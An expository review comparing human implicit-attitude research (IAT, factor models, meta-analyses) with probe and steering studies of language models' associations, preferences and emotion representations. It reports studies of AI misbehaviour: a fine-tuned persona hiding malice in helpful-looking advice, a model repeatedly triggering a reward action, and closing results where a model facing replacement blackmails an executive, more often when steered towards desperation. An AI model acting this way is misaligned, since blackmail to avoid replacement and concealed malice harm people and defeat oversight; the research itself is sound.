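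The dispute is about factors, which are unobserved quantities that researchers assume in order to explain why people's scores on several measures rise and fall together. In a one-factor model, a single quantity, such as prejudice, influences every measure. In a two-factor model, one quantity influences the indirect measures and another influences the explicit ones, though the two may be correlated, as height and weight are.

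Each model predicts how strongly any two measures should correlate:

expected correlation = loading of measure 1 × loading of measure 2 × correlation between their factors

A loading is the correlation between a measure and its factor. If both measures reflect the same factor, the last term is 1.

Suppose the loadings are .50 for an IAT, .40 for a priming test, and .80 and .70 for two questionnaires. The table compares a single factor with two factors that correlate at .50. The last column also assumes a single attitude, but the questionnaires reflect it only half as well, and something else, such as political opinion, influences both questionnaires.

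| Pair of measures | One factor | Two factors | One attitude, plus political opinion in the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT and priming | .20 | .20 | .20 |
| Both questionnaires | .56 | .56 | .56 |
| IAT and first questionnaire | .40 | .20 | .20 |
| Priming and second questionnaire | .28 | .14 | .14 |

The simple one-factor model predicts stronger correlations between the two kinds of measure, so data can rule it out. But the last two columns are identical, so a researcher who found those correlations could say either that people have two attitudes or that they have one and the questionnaires also measure their politics.

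This problem is especially serious for Cunningham and colleagues' data, because their only explicit measure was the Modern Racism Scale, which the students completed four times. A student's answers might agree across the four occasions because of a lasting attitude towards Black people, or because of lasting opinions about the government and the media. The original analysis treated everything that persisted in these answers as explicit attitude. Schimmack attributed part of it to the general attitude and the rest to the questionnaire itself. The two models fit the data about equally well, so their fit can't show which is right.

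Schimmack also looked for day-to-day changes in prejudice. If the students' attitudes had shifted between sessions, measures taken on the same day should have shared variation specific to that day, but Schimmack found no consistent sign of this. Attitudes therefore seemed stable over about two months. This stability is equally consistent with an old evaluation that persists beneath a newer one and with a single lasting attitude.

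Bar-Anan and Vianello used several measures of attitudes to race, politics and the self, with a much larger sample. Using several topics helps to separate attitudes from habits of responding. If some people get extreme scores on every IAT, for example, researchers can attribute this to the test instead of counting it as an implicit attitude to each topic. They found that two related attitudes for each topic explained the data better than one. This is better evidence for two factors than the study of 93 students, but comparing topics can't remove an influence that is specific to one of them. Reluctance to sound racist would affect questionnaires about race much more than those about political parties.

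Even if there are two factors, people need not have two stored evaluations. Carla has one automatic reaction and a lasting wish to be fair. If people differ in how strongly they want to be fair, those differences will affect all their questionnaire answers but few of their IAT scores. The questionnaires will then share something that the IAT doesn't measure, so a two-factor model will fit better even though everyone has a single evaluation of the group.

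A one-factor model can also fit when everyone has two attitudes. Suppose everyone has an old evaluation and a new one, and the new one is always 5 points higher. One person has –4 and +1, another has –2 and +3, and a third has 0 and +5. The two sets of evaluations correlate perfectly, so one factor is enough to fit them. Factor models describe differences between people, so they can show that indirect and explicit measures rank people differently, but not what any one person has in memory.

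### Post-training that increased a bias

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined how post-training changes a language model's associations. It compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had only been pretrained, with the aligned version, which had the same pretraining followed by post-training.

Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. The explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed with a statement, for example that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". The indirect prompts, a version of the word-association test, asked the model to assign such words to "black" or "white" itself. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant words, or words about guilt and innocence. They kept the prompts in each pair as similar as they could in length, word order and content, so mismatched tests are a less likely explanation for any difference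 in results than in many earlier comparisons.

| Measure | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Stereotyped word associations | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Bias on word association rose from about 64% in the base model to 91% in the aligned model, so the aligned model's associations can't simply be the ones the base model already had. If post-training had only taught the model to deny racist associations learned in pretraining, without removing them, the bias should have stayed at about 64%.

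Sun and colleagues propose that post-training changed how the model interprets "black" and "white", which can refer to races or colours. On their account, when a prompt is clearly about race, the aligned model represents the words as races and avoids the stereotype. When the prompt is ambiguous, the model tends to represent them as colours, so nothing prevents it from pairing "black" with unpleasant things.

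The aligned model's answers to less ambiguous prompts support this. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, stereotyped associations fell to 38.5%, below the unbiased level. When they made clear that the words were colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as for the ambiguous prompts.

They then looked inside two smaller versions, the base and aligned models of Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. The procedure had four steps:

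1. They gave the model a word-association prompt and saved its activations for "black" and "white".
2. They gave it a question about what a masked word refers to, with "race" and "color" as the possible answers.
3. They put the saved activations in place of those for the masked word.
4. They measured how much this raised or lowered the probability of each answer.

The score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". For example, if the activations raised "color" by 0.12 and lowered "race" by 0.07, the score would be 0.12 − (−0.07) = 0.19. A positive score means the activations represent colour more than race.

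| Words in the association prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", ambiguous | –0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", clearly colours | –0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names associated with a race | –0.038 | –0.345 |

The base model represented both meanings about equally in every condition. The aligned model sharply distinguished names from colours and treated the ambiguous words as colours. Sun and colleagues found a similar result with a different method, in which the models described their own activations in words. On the word-association prompts, the aligned model mentioned race 74.4% less often than the base model.

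If failing to represent race causes the bias, making the model represent race should reduce it. Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the word-association prompts. Stereotyped associations in the aligned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The effect was largest when they changed early layers, and it was small or absent from about the eighteenth of the model's 32 layers onwards. This suggests that the model resolves the meanings of the words before it pairs them.

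They also trained the model on 431 examples in which it had to treat "black" and "white" as races. That reduced the figure to 42.4%, but the examples included statements about racial disparities, so the training may have made the model more cautious about race in general. Inserting activations, a more specific test, removed a little over half of the excess above 50%. The model's failure to represent race therefore seems to explain much of the bias, though perhaps not all.

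These results are hard to reconcile with a hidden evaluation of Black people left over from pretraining. Making the model represent race should have brought out such an evaluation, but it reduced the bias. The aligned model's two answers seem to conflict because a reader takes both to be about race, but for the model one is mostly about race and the other mostly about colour. In the terms of the attitude literature, the two measures have different objects, as they would if Anna sincerely praised her neighbours and disliked black paint.

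An older evaluation may still survive, because the association between the colour black and bad things probably comes from ordinary text. Sun and colleagues found the association but did not trace its origin. Coming from ordinary text would not necessarily make the bias harmless. They count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever produced it, and a user who sees "black" paired with "guilty" has good reason to object.

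Sun and colleagues found low explicit bias in the 70B model, but they did the patching and the interventions on the 8B model, which agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes even after post-training. The smaller model was therefore not "explicitly unbiased" to begin with. Training it to treat "black" and "white" as races also lowered its explicit bias, to between 0.5% and 15.1% depending on which layers they trained. The mechanism depends on the double meanings of those two words, so it can't explain stereotyped answers about Julia and Ben. It might explain why GPT-4 got the maximum score when Bai and colleagues had it sort words between "white" and "black", but Sun and colleagues studied only Llama models.

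### Preferences that change with the persona

Gilg and colleagues studied models' preferences among tasks, which are closer to goals than racial associations are. They also looked for an underlying evaluation that stays the same whatever character a model presents.

Gilg and colleagues trained a probe to predict the choices of Gemma 3 27B in its default assistant persona. A probe could do this by recognising the topic, without detecting any evaluation, if the model likes mathematics and dislikes harmful requests, for example. To check for this, they trained the probe on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the one left out. The correlation between its predictions and the model's utilities fell only from .87 to .83 in Gemma, and from .94 to .87 in Qwen 3.5 122B.

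They also trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers representing its content. The encoder's output reflects the task description but not the chosen model's reaction to it. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the first, especially for new topics. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the project, reports that predictions from a smaller encoder correlated with the utilities at .35 across topics, compared with .82 for the probe on Gemma.

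The earlier account also predicted the post-trained model's choices from the base model's activations. Across topics, the correlation was .63. Much of the information was therefore available before post-training, but this doesn't mean the base model already had the same preferences. It may represent features of tasks, such as whether they would hurt someone, that post-training later turned into reasons for choosing. The two models differed most on topics that post-training tends to concentrate on, including harmful requests, mathematics and coding.

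Gilg and colleagues then used prompts to give Gemma six other personas, including a mathematician who disliked vague tasks, a slacker who avoided effort, and an "evil" character called Damien Kross who enjoyed cruelty. They measured each persona's choices separately. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at –.15, so it tended slightly to prefer what the assistant avoided.

If the probe had only learned the assistant's ranking of tasks, its predictions for the evil persona should also have correlated with that persona's utilities at about –.15. When the researchers applied the probe to activations recorded under the evil persona, the correlation was +.24, which is positive but weak, accounting for about 6% of the variance. In all 42 pairings of one persona for training with another for testing, the probe did better than it would have by repeating the preferences it was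 trained on, and the average correlation was about .44.

The clearest case uses pairs of harmful and harmless tasks on the same subject. The researchers wrote a reply that carried out each task, put it in the conversation as if Gemma had written it, and read the probe at the end of the reply. The table gives the average reading for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

| Source of the reading | Assistant persona | Evil persona |
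|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma | –4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | –3.23 | –1.01 |

Under the assistant persona, both probes rated harmful tasks lower. Under the evil persona, the probe on Gemma's activations rated them higher, but the probe on the text encoder did not. The encoder's input also included the persona prompt, so the change in wording doesn't easily explain the reversal. Something in Gemma's activations had changed from representing these tasks as bad to representing them as good.

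The reversal depended on the model and on where the researchers read the probe. When they read it at the end of the user's request instead, the difference between harmful and harmless tasks shrank towards zero but kept its sign. In Qwen, the difference shrank at both positions without reversing. In these cases, the evil persona looks more like a weakened version of the assistant than like its opposite.

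Steering gave a more consistent result. The researchers repeated their steering experiment under each of the six personas, still using the assistant's preference direction. On average, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 5% at one extreme of steering to about 95% at the other. Steering could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, although its prompt told it to want nothing to do with them. This counts against the possibility that the direction only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

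In open-ended conversation, the effect of steering depended on the persona. Under the evil persona, adding the direction raised a judge's average rating of how evil Gemma's replies were from 3.1 to 4.9. Under the assistant persona, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. The direction seems to stand for something like "good, by the standards of the current character"; it evidently doesn't stand for evil or helpfulness.

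### Looking for a preference under every persona

Some people think of a language model's personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent had its own preferences, they should influence the probe's readings whichever persona the model was presenting. Gilg and colleagues tested one version of this idea, in which the assistant's preferences underlie those of every other persona.

The researchers trained a probe on one persona, applied it to another, and looked at the errors. If the assistant's preferences were always present, the predictions should lean towards them. For example, if a probe trained on the slacker overestimates how much the evil persona likes some tasks, those should tend to be tasks that the assistant likes. Instead, they tended to be tasks that the slacker likes. Once the researchers controlled for the tested persona's preferences, the predictions correlated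 at .67 with the training persona's preferences and at .29 with the assistant's. Some correlation with the assistant's preferences is unsurprising, because most of the personas have somewhat similar ones. When the researchers also controlled for the training persona's preferences, the predictions leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's preferences than towards the assistant's.

The researchers concluded that there was no clear preference independent of persona. The test is less informative about an evaluation left over from pretraining, which may not resemble the preferences of the assistant or any of the other six personas. It also covers only what this kind of probe can detect. When the researchers completely removed the preference direction from Gemma's activations, the model still made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs. So other directions must carry enough information for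 it to choose, and one of them could in principle carry an older preference.

Still, the results for prompted personas don't fit one fixed attitude well. On the editing version of the one-attitude view, Gemma playing Damien Kross would keep its usual evaluation of harmful tasks and only choose differently, so the probe should still score those tasks as bad. In some readings it scored them as much less bad, and at the end of Gemma's replies it scored them as good. The persona prompt had changed the internal evaluation as well as the choice.

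Two fixed attitudes don't fit much better, because the model can represent too many sets of preferences. Telling the model that it adored or hated cheese changed both its choices and the probe's readings for tasks about cheese. Across several such subjects, the two changes correlated at .95. In another test, the researchers gave Gemma two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed only in the last sentence, which described the character as either fascinated or bored by some topic. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the reading for the task on that topic changed more in the expected direction than the reading for any of the other 49 tasks. The model probably had not stored a complete set of preferences for each character before reading about them. More plausibly, it works out from the text what the character would like, and represents the result in a similar way each time.

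A supporter of the two-attitudes view could reply that pretraining and post-training might each have left a set of evaluations in the weights. The prompt would determine which set the model uses, and the shared direction would represent the result. These experiments don't rule this out, but the shared direction isn't evidence for it either, because a single process that adapts to the prompt would produce the same readings. The human counterpart of that process would be constructing an attitude when one is needed, which Fazio accepts that people do for an office window pane but not for cockroaches.

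### When training creates the persona

A prompted persona may be a poor model of what post-training does. The two-attitudes view is about lasting change, and a prompt, unlike post-training, doesn't change the model's weights.

Gilg and colleagues therefore trained Qwen 3.5 122B on 1,485 examples until it behaved like a sadist, choosing the harmful task in 78% of pairs. Here the preference probe hardly transferred between the two personas. The assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at –.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's at +.05. Each probe did well within its own persona, at .94 for the assistant and .71 for the sadist. The new preferences seem to have had their own representation, which is closer to what the two-attitudes view would predict.

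But the training may not be the reason. The successful transfers between prompted personas were in Gemma, and Qwen differs from it in size and design. Steering also failed in Qwen, where its largest effect on choices was about a fifteenth of that in Gemma. In a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, a probe did transfer to personas created by training, and it predicted the preferences of all 11 better than the original model's preferences did. One of these personas had learned to hide malice in advice that looked helpful. Its utilities correlated with the original model's at –.14, but the probe's predictions correlated with them at +.25, much as with Damien Kross.

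Even in Qwen, separate representations don't show that the old preferences survived, because the reported comparison is between the assistant's probe and the sadist's new choices. To test this, researchers would have to run the assistant's probe on the sadist's activations and compare its readings with the choices the model made before it became a sadist. A strong correlation would mean that the activations still contained the old ranking of tasks. But the ranking could be there only as information about what assistants usually prefer, so researchers would also have to steer along the probe's direction and see whether the old choices came back.

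## Which measure predicts and changes behaviour

Researchers can also compare two conflicting measures by how well each predicts what a person or model does. On the two-attitudes view, indirect measures should be better at predicting spontaneous behaviour, and explicit measures better at predicting deliberate behaviour. Whether a probe or a self-report gives any warning of harmful actions may matter more to a language model's developer than how many sets of goals the model has.

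### Why reviews of the IAT disagree

Psychologists have used a race IAT to predict how far people sit from a Black person, and an IAT about body weight to predict whom Swedish managers hire. Three large reviews of such studies seem to conflict. In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues combined 184 samples on topics from race to politics and consumer brands. On average, IAT scores correlated at .274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions (about 8% of the variance), and self-reports correlated at .361 (about 13%). In the 32 samples about behaviour between Black and White people, however, the IAT was the better predictor.

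*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covers only race and ethnicity. It concludes that the Implicit Association Test (IAT) was a poor predictor of everything except brain activity, and no better than simple explicit measures. The largest review, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues), covers 36,071 people and also includes groups defined by gender, age, sexuality and illness. It estimates the unique contributions to predicting behaviour at .14 for implicit measures and .11 for explicit measures.

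A unique contribution is the number of standard deviations by which behaviour changes, on average, when one measure is one standard deviation higher and the other stays the same. It is usually smaller than a plain correlation if the two measures overlap, so a unique contribution of .14 doesn't mean that the IAT predicts behaviour half as well as the correlation of .274 suggested.

The reviews also cover different topics. As Oswald and colleagues point out, self-report did better than the IAT in seven of the nine areas in the 2009 review, including politics and alcohol. The IAT did better on race partly because self-reports predicted behaviour unusually poorly there, with a correlation of only about .12. Two earlier reviews of explicit prejudice measures had found correlations of .24 and .26. If the self-reports in the 2009 review had done that well, the IAT would not have come out ahead in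 any area.

The 2009 review also gave each sample a single correlation, averaged across every outcome the researchers had measured. If an IAT correlates at .50 with brain activity, .05 with seating distance and .05 with a hiring decision, the average is .20. That makes the test look moderately useful even though it barely predicts how people treat each other. Oswald and colleagues analysed six kinds of outcome separately, which showed that brain activity was the exception to the weak correlations.

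The studies varied a great deal in method. Kurdi and colleagues found an average correlation of .37 where researchers had set out to study the link with behaviour, used a standard IAT with clearly opposed words, measured how people treated one group compared with another, and chose a behaviour closely related to the test. The average was .02 in studies that did poorly on these features. As an example of the last feature, an IAT about identifying with science is closely related to enrolling in a mathematics class, but one about race has little to do with smoking. Structural fit makes a large difference to these correlations, as it does to those between implicit and explicit measures. The .37 and the .02 rest on only 13 and 6 cases, though, and researchers who set out to find a link may be more likely to publish when they find one.

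Small samples also make the evidence harder to interpret. A study needs about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .15, but the samples in the 2009 review averaged 81 people. Kurdi and colleagues judged most of the studies in their own review far too small.

### What the predictions say about the attitudes

The two-attitudes view's prediction did not hold up well. Kurdi and colleagues found that the IAT predicted easily controlled behaviour about as well as behaviour that is hard to control. This is a rough test because reviewers have to judge afterwards how much control people had. Oswald and colleagues could not reproduce some of the 2009 review's judgements, and it is hard to say whether someone has more control over a spoken remark than over a rating on a screen.

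It may seem that two measures must reflect two attitudes if each predicts something the other misses. But two noisy measures of one attitude would do the same. Suppose an IAT and a questionnaire each correlate at .50 with a single attitude, which correlates at .40 with some behaviour. Each measure then correlates at .20 with the behaviour, and they correlate at .25 with each other. The unique contribution of each is

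(.20 – .25 × .20) / (1 – .25²) = .16

because each one corrects some of the other's errors. Kurdi and colleagues used a statistical method that can allow for random error, so their figures are better evidence for two constructs than a simple comparison would be. The method can't rule out that each measure happens to match a different part of the behaviour.

In the 2009 review, both measures predicted behaviour better when they agreed more closely. This would happen if a person had a single strong attitude that showed up in everything they did, but also if they had two attitudes that happened to agree.

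### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

If an association revealed by an indirect measure causes behaviour, changing the association should change the behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, of procedures intended to shift such measures. It linked the many different procedures in a network, so that even those never tested against each other could be compared. If procedure A beats B by 0.3 standard deviations in one study and B beats C by 0.1 in another, A should beat C by about 0.4.

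Implicit measures shifted, often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. The most effective procedures repeatedly paired concepts, gave people a goal or made heavy demands on their attention. Threatening people, affirming their sense of self or changing their mood had the smallest effects. Explicit measures shifted less than implicit ones, and behaviour hardly changed. The changes in implicit measures did not account for the small changes in behaviour.

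Even if the associations do matter, we should expect their effect on behaviour to be small. Suppose the unique contribution of .14 is entirely causal. A procedure that shifts the IAT by 0.3 standard deviations should then shift behaviour by 0.3 × .14 = 0.042 standard deviations. A study would need nearly 9,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. The review is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Most of the studies also used one short session, which may be too little to change how someone treats other people.

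Some procedures may have changed only test performance. For instance, researchers can shift an IAT score by telling people to fake their responses. Forscher and colleagues take no position on whether implicit and explicit measures reflect one stored representation or two, and a supporter of the two-attitudes view could say that these procedures left the older attitude unchanged. If so, a few minutes in a laboratory can change the score without changing the attitude, and the score may not be a good guide to a lasting attitude.

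### The view that the test registers a person's surroundings

In *The Bias of Crowds*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) tried to explain why implicit bias is strong and widespread on average, yet individuals' scores are unstable over a few weeks. Young children also show about as much bias as adults, which suggests that people learn it early, but it is hard to see how something learned in childhood could last decades if it doesn't last a month.

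On one account, indirect measures mostly reflect which thoughts a person's surroundings bring to mind. If local news often shows Black suspects, and the poorer streets in town are mostly Black, many residents will easily think of unpleasant associations with Black people. Individual scores vary because one person has just watched the news and another has just had lunch with a Black friend. Averaging over many people cancels these passing influences and leaves the influence of the place, much as the average of many poor guesses at an animal's weight can be close to the truth. Children score like adults because they live in the same surroundings.

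The best argument for this view is that scores seem to be more informative about places than about people. Police kill disproportionately more Black people in American regions with stronger average bias. In countries where people associate science more strongly with men, boys do better in science relative to girls. Bias is also stronger today in parts of the United States where a larger share of the population was once enslaved, and present inequalities, such as segregation and Black poverty, statistically account for that link. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* (Galvan and Payne, 2024) applies the idea to the larger question of why racial disparities have persisted in the United States although openly prejudiced attitudes have declined since the 1960s.

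Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, reply that people have lasting individual biases, which the tests measure with a lot of error. Averaging many people's scores also removes this error, so it would produce the same stable differences between places. The table shows two imaginary cases in which researchers test 400 people in each place, then another 400 there later.

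| | Surroundings only | Personal biases and error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between places | 5% | 5% |
| Lasting variation between people in the same place | 0% | 45% |
| Passing influences and error | 95% | 50% |
| Retest correlation for individuals | .05 | .50 |
| Retest correlation for the averages of places | .95 | .95 |

The averages are equally stable in both cases, so their stability doesn't support either view. Individual scores do differ, and the actual retest correlation for the IAT is about .50. Something about individuals must therefore last, though this could be an attitude or their neighbourhood and the news they watch.

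The surroundings view doesn't require the extreme case in the first column. *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021), a reply to Connor and Evers, accepts that a score could reflect both the person and the environment. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Personal and the Social* (Rivers, Rees and colleagues, 2017) had also argued this. The disagreement is then over how much each contributes. Experiments that change only the surroundings are more informative than averages. In one, the presence of a Black experimenter changed people's implicit scores but not their explicit ones. If much of the score depends on the surroundings in this way, Anna's quick dislike of the neighbouring group may depend on what she hears about it now, and she might lose it by moving to another city.

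### The view that an attitude is a whole pattern

Some philosophers give a different reason to doubt that there is a hidden attitude. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, argues that to have an attitude is to "live a certain way". Someone who loves baseball enjoys watching it, makes time for it, talks about it and cares who wins. None of these things is the love itself, and the love needn't be a separate inner state behind them. Edouard Machery similarly treats attitudes as traits, and thinks that an indirect measure picks up only one of the many mental processes that contribute to a trait.

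On this view, each measure samples part of the pattern. A questionnaire samples what Anna is disposed to say, and the IAT samples how she sorts words in a hurry. Asking which one shows her real attitude is like asking whether someone who is talkative at work and silent at parties is really an extravert. Once we have described when the person talks and when they don't, there is nothing more to discover. Since a person can fit one part of a pattern and not another, it isn't surprising that the measures correlate weakly, or that a short procedure can change how quickly people sort words without changing the rest of their behaviour.

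Schwitzgebel's best argument uses two imaginary cases. In the first, a brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's mind, where a theory says beliefs are stored. But Andi guesses that newborn giraffes are three feet tall at most, and is surprised when a zookeeper says they are taller. It seems wrong to say that she believes the stored sentence. In the second case, visitors from another planet gladly trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan how to get more of it and feel pleased when they succeed. We would say that they value molybdenum more than gold even if we knew nothing about what is inside their heads. So a stored representation seems neither sufficient nor necessary for an attitude.

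The first case applies easily to a language model that represents the wishes of rebellious machines in stories but never resists being switched off. The second is harder to apply because Schwitzgebel counts conscious feelings as part of the usual pattern, and nobody knows whether models have them.

One reply is that researchers often want to know what someone will do in circumstances that haven't come up. Two models might behave identically in every test even though one would sabotage its developers if it thought it could get away with it. Schwitzgebel can say that these models already differ in their dispositions, because an attitude includes what one would do as well as what one has done. That seems right, but nobody can observe such a disposition until something triggers it. Until then, evidence from inside the model may be the best available, even if the attitude consists of the whole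 pattern of dispositions.

### When a model's self-report predicts its choices

Some experiments find that models choose much as they say they would. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do a task. The models rated coding tasks high and tedious ones, such as counting to a billion, low. When asked again, they gave similar ratings (average correlation .88). In separate conversations, each model chose one of two tasks and carried it out, and tended to choose the one it had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average, but when it switched, its ratings of the two tasks did not reliably differ.

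The researchers could also change the ratings and the choices together. Telling models that effort would make no difference lowered the ratings and led models to avoid the task, while promising $1,000 raised the ratings and led models to choose the task more often. The ratings also correlated at .33 to .41 with how well the models did the tasks, as graded by another model. That link is harder to interpret, because some tasks, such as counting to a billion, are impossible for any model to finish, whatever its motivation. A model may also rate coding highly because it has learned what assistants are good at, and someone unfamiliar with the model might predict its choices equally well from the task descriptions. Nahum and colleagues show that the ratings are useful, but not that they come from a motivational state.

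Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models move around a virtual building. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, and filled one room with letters on its favourite topics. The other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could choose what to read. In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost ten times as much as entering the critical one, and in others the critical room paid ten times as much. The table gives the average number of favourite-topic letters and critical letters a model read per session, in that order.

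| Model | No costs or rewards | Favourite room costs most | Critical room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly preferred the topics they had named, at least when nothing else was at stake. Sonnet 3.7 read roughly the same amount in every room. Its stated interests had also been less pronounced in one version of the question, so it may have had weaker preferences.

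The results with coins are hard to interpret. The coins bought nothing except entry to rooms, and nobody told the models whether to save them. Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out when it had plenty left. In several sessions, Sonnet 4 collected rewards by repeatedly triggering the action for entering the room with the highest reward. This could mean its interest in philosophy was weak, or that it treated collecting coins as the goal of the exercise.

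### When it doesn't

Personality questionnaires have done much worse. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, along with tests of risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model clearly did better than chance, at 82%.

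The direction of the relationship in humans may be the wrong standard for models. Even if extraverted people take more risks, a model that describes itself as extraverted won't necessarily turn over more cards in a game. A second experiment avoids this problem. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as far more agreeable, but the instruction had little or no consistent effect on how readily they gave in to a user's opinion.

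In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the two measures more closely. They rewrote questionnaire items as statements about giving advice, such as recommending that an angry person try to see the other side. They turned each statement into realistic dilemmas and had 25 models advise the user in their own words. In one dilemma, the user has five minutes left to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who considered this dilemma preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

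To compare self-reports with advice, the researchers used only dilemmas that divided people, so that a model couldn't follow an obvious social norm. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the middle of a rating scale needn't correspond to half of a particular set of dilemmas. A generally cautious person might also favour quick action when both options are reasonable. But a difference in scales can't explain why the self-reports often failed to show which models were more impulsive than others.

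Whether a model's answers predict its choices probably depends on how closely the question matches the choice. Nahum and colleagues asked about a task and then offered the model that same task, whereas a questionnaire asks about a general tendency that many details of a situation can override. Kocielnik and colleagues' better results with specific questions support this explanation. Differences between models don't account for the successes and failures, since GPT-4o was tested by both Nahum and colleagues and Han and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet 4 by Tagliabue and Dung as well as by Taubenfeld and colleagues.

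The successful studies also compared very different options within one model, such as writing code and counting to a billion. A self-report can easily predict a choice like that. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models that had all described themselves as fairly unimpulsive, which left little variation in the self-reports to predict behaviour from. Post-training probably contributes to this similarity. Han and colleagues found that it made models describe themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and made most of these descriptions more consistent. Developers have more reason to train an assistant to sound prudent than to train it to name a particular favourite topic.

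Researchers could separate these influences by asking a model how inclined it would be to recommend booking the trip to Iceland, then presenting the dilemma in a new conversation. If such specific answers predicted the advice, the problem would be that the original questions were too general. If specific answers also failed to predict it, training to sound prudent would be the more likely cause.

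### Whose emotion a probe reads

A probe's reading may reflect what the conversation is about, just as an IAT score may reflect what the local news brings to mind. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and averaged its activations over each set. They then subtracted the average for all the emotions to get a direction for each one.

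These directions respond to the emotion that matters at the current point in the text, whoever has it. They mostly reflect the emotion of whoever is speaking, user or assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate directions for the other speaker's emotions. But when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, they got almost the same directions, so the model seems to have no special set for itself.

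In one of their examples, a user feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the probe's reading for "terrified" rose. The probe wasn't tracking the user's mood, which was cheerful, and seems to have responded to the danger instead. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) raises the concern that earlier studies of emotion in language models used texts containing words such as "devastated" and may have found only a response to those words. The painkiller example bears on this concern because only the number changed.

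Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on conversations in which characters felt one thing and talked about another. The probe identified the hidden emotion far more often than chance on similar conversations, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. They suspect the probe had learned quirks of the training material. The model may have no such lasting state, or it may infer the state from earlier text when needed.

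How well the probe predicts the emotion in the reply therefore depends heavily on where researchers read it. The correlation was .59 at the end of the user's message and .87 at the last token before the reply. An average over many whole conversations could mostly reflect what users tend to talk about, just as a city's average IAT score may reflect what its residents tend to see.

The comparison with people fails in one respect, because Anna exists apart from her surroundings and keeps her memories when she moves, while the assistant is a character that the model produces partly from the conversation so far. When the model writes the assistant's next line, a representation of what this character feels may be the closest thing the assistant has to a state of its own. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore argue against dismissing such representations as mere storytelling, since they affect what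 the assistant does.

### What steering adds

Their evidence for that effect comes from steering, in which researchers directly change the quantity they measured inside a language model. A psychologist can't strengthen one association in Anna's mind, leave everything else as it was and watch how she treats people. The procedures that Forscher and colleagues reviewed acted on the whole person, and usually changed the measure only a little.

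Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo rating. Activities that produced a higher reading for "blissful" tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of .71. For "hostile", the correlation was –.74. They then steered the model by adding an emotion's direction while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the ones that best predicted the ratings also tended to change them most when added. However, the model only named its choices and did not carry out the activities.

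A second experiment measured more serious behaviour. The model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested.

| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
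| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
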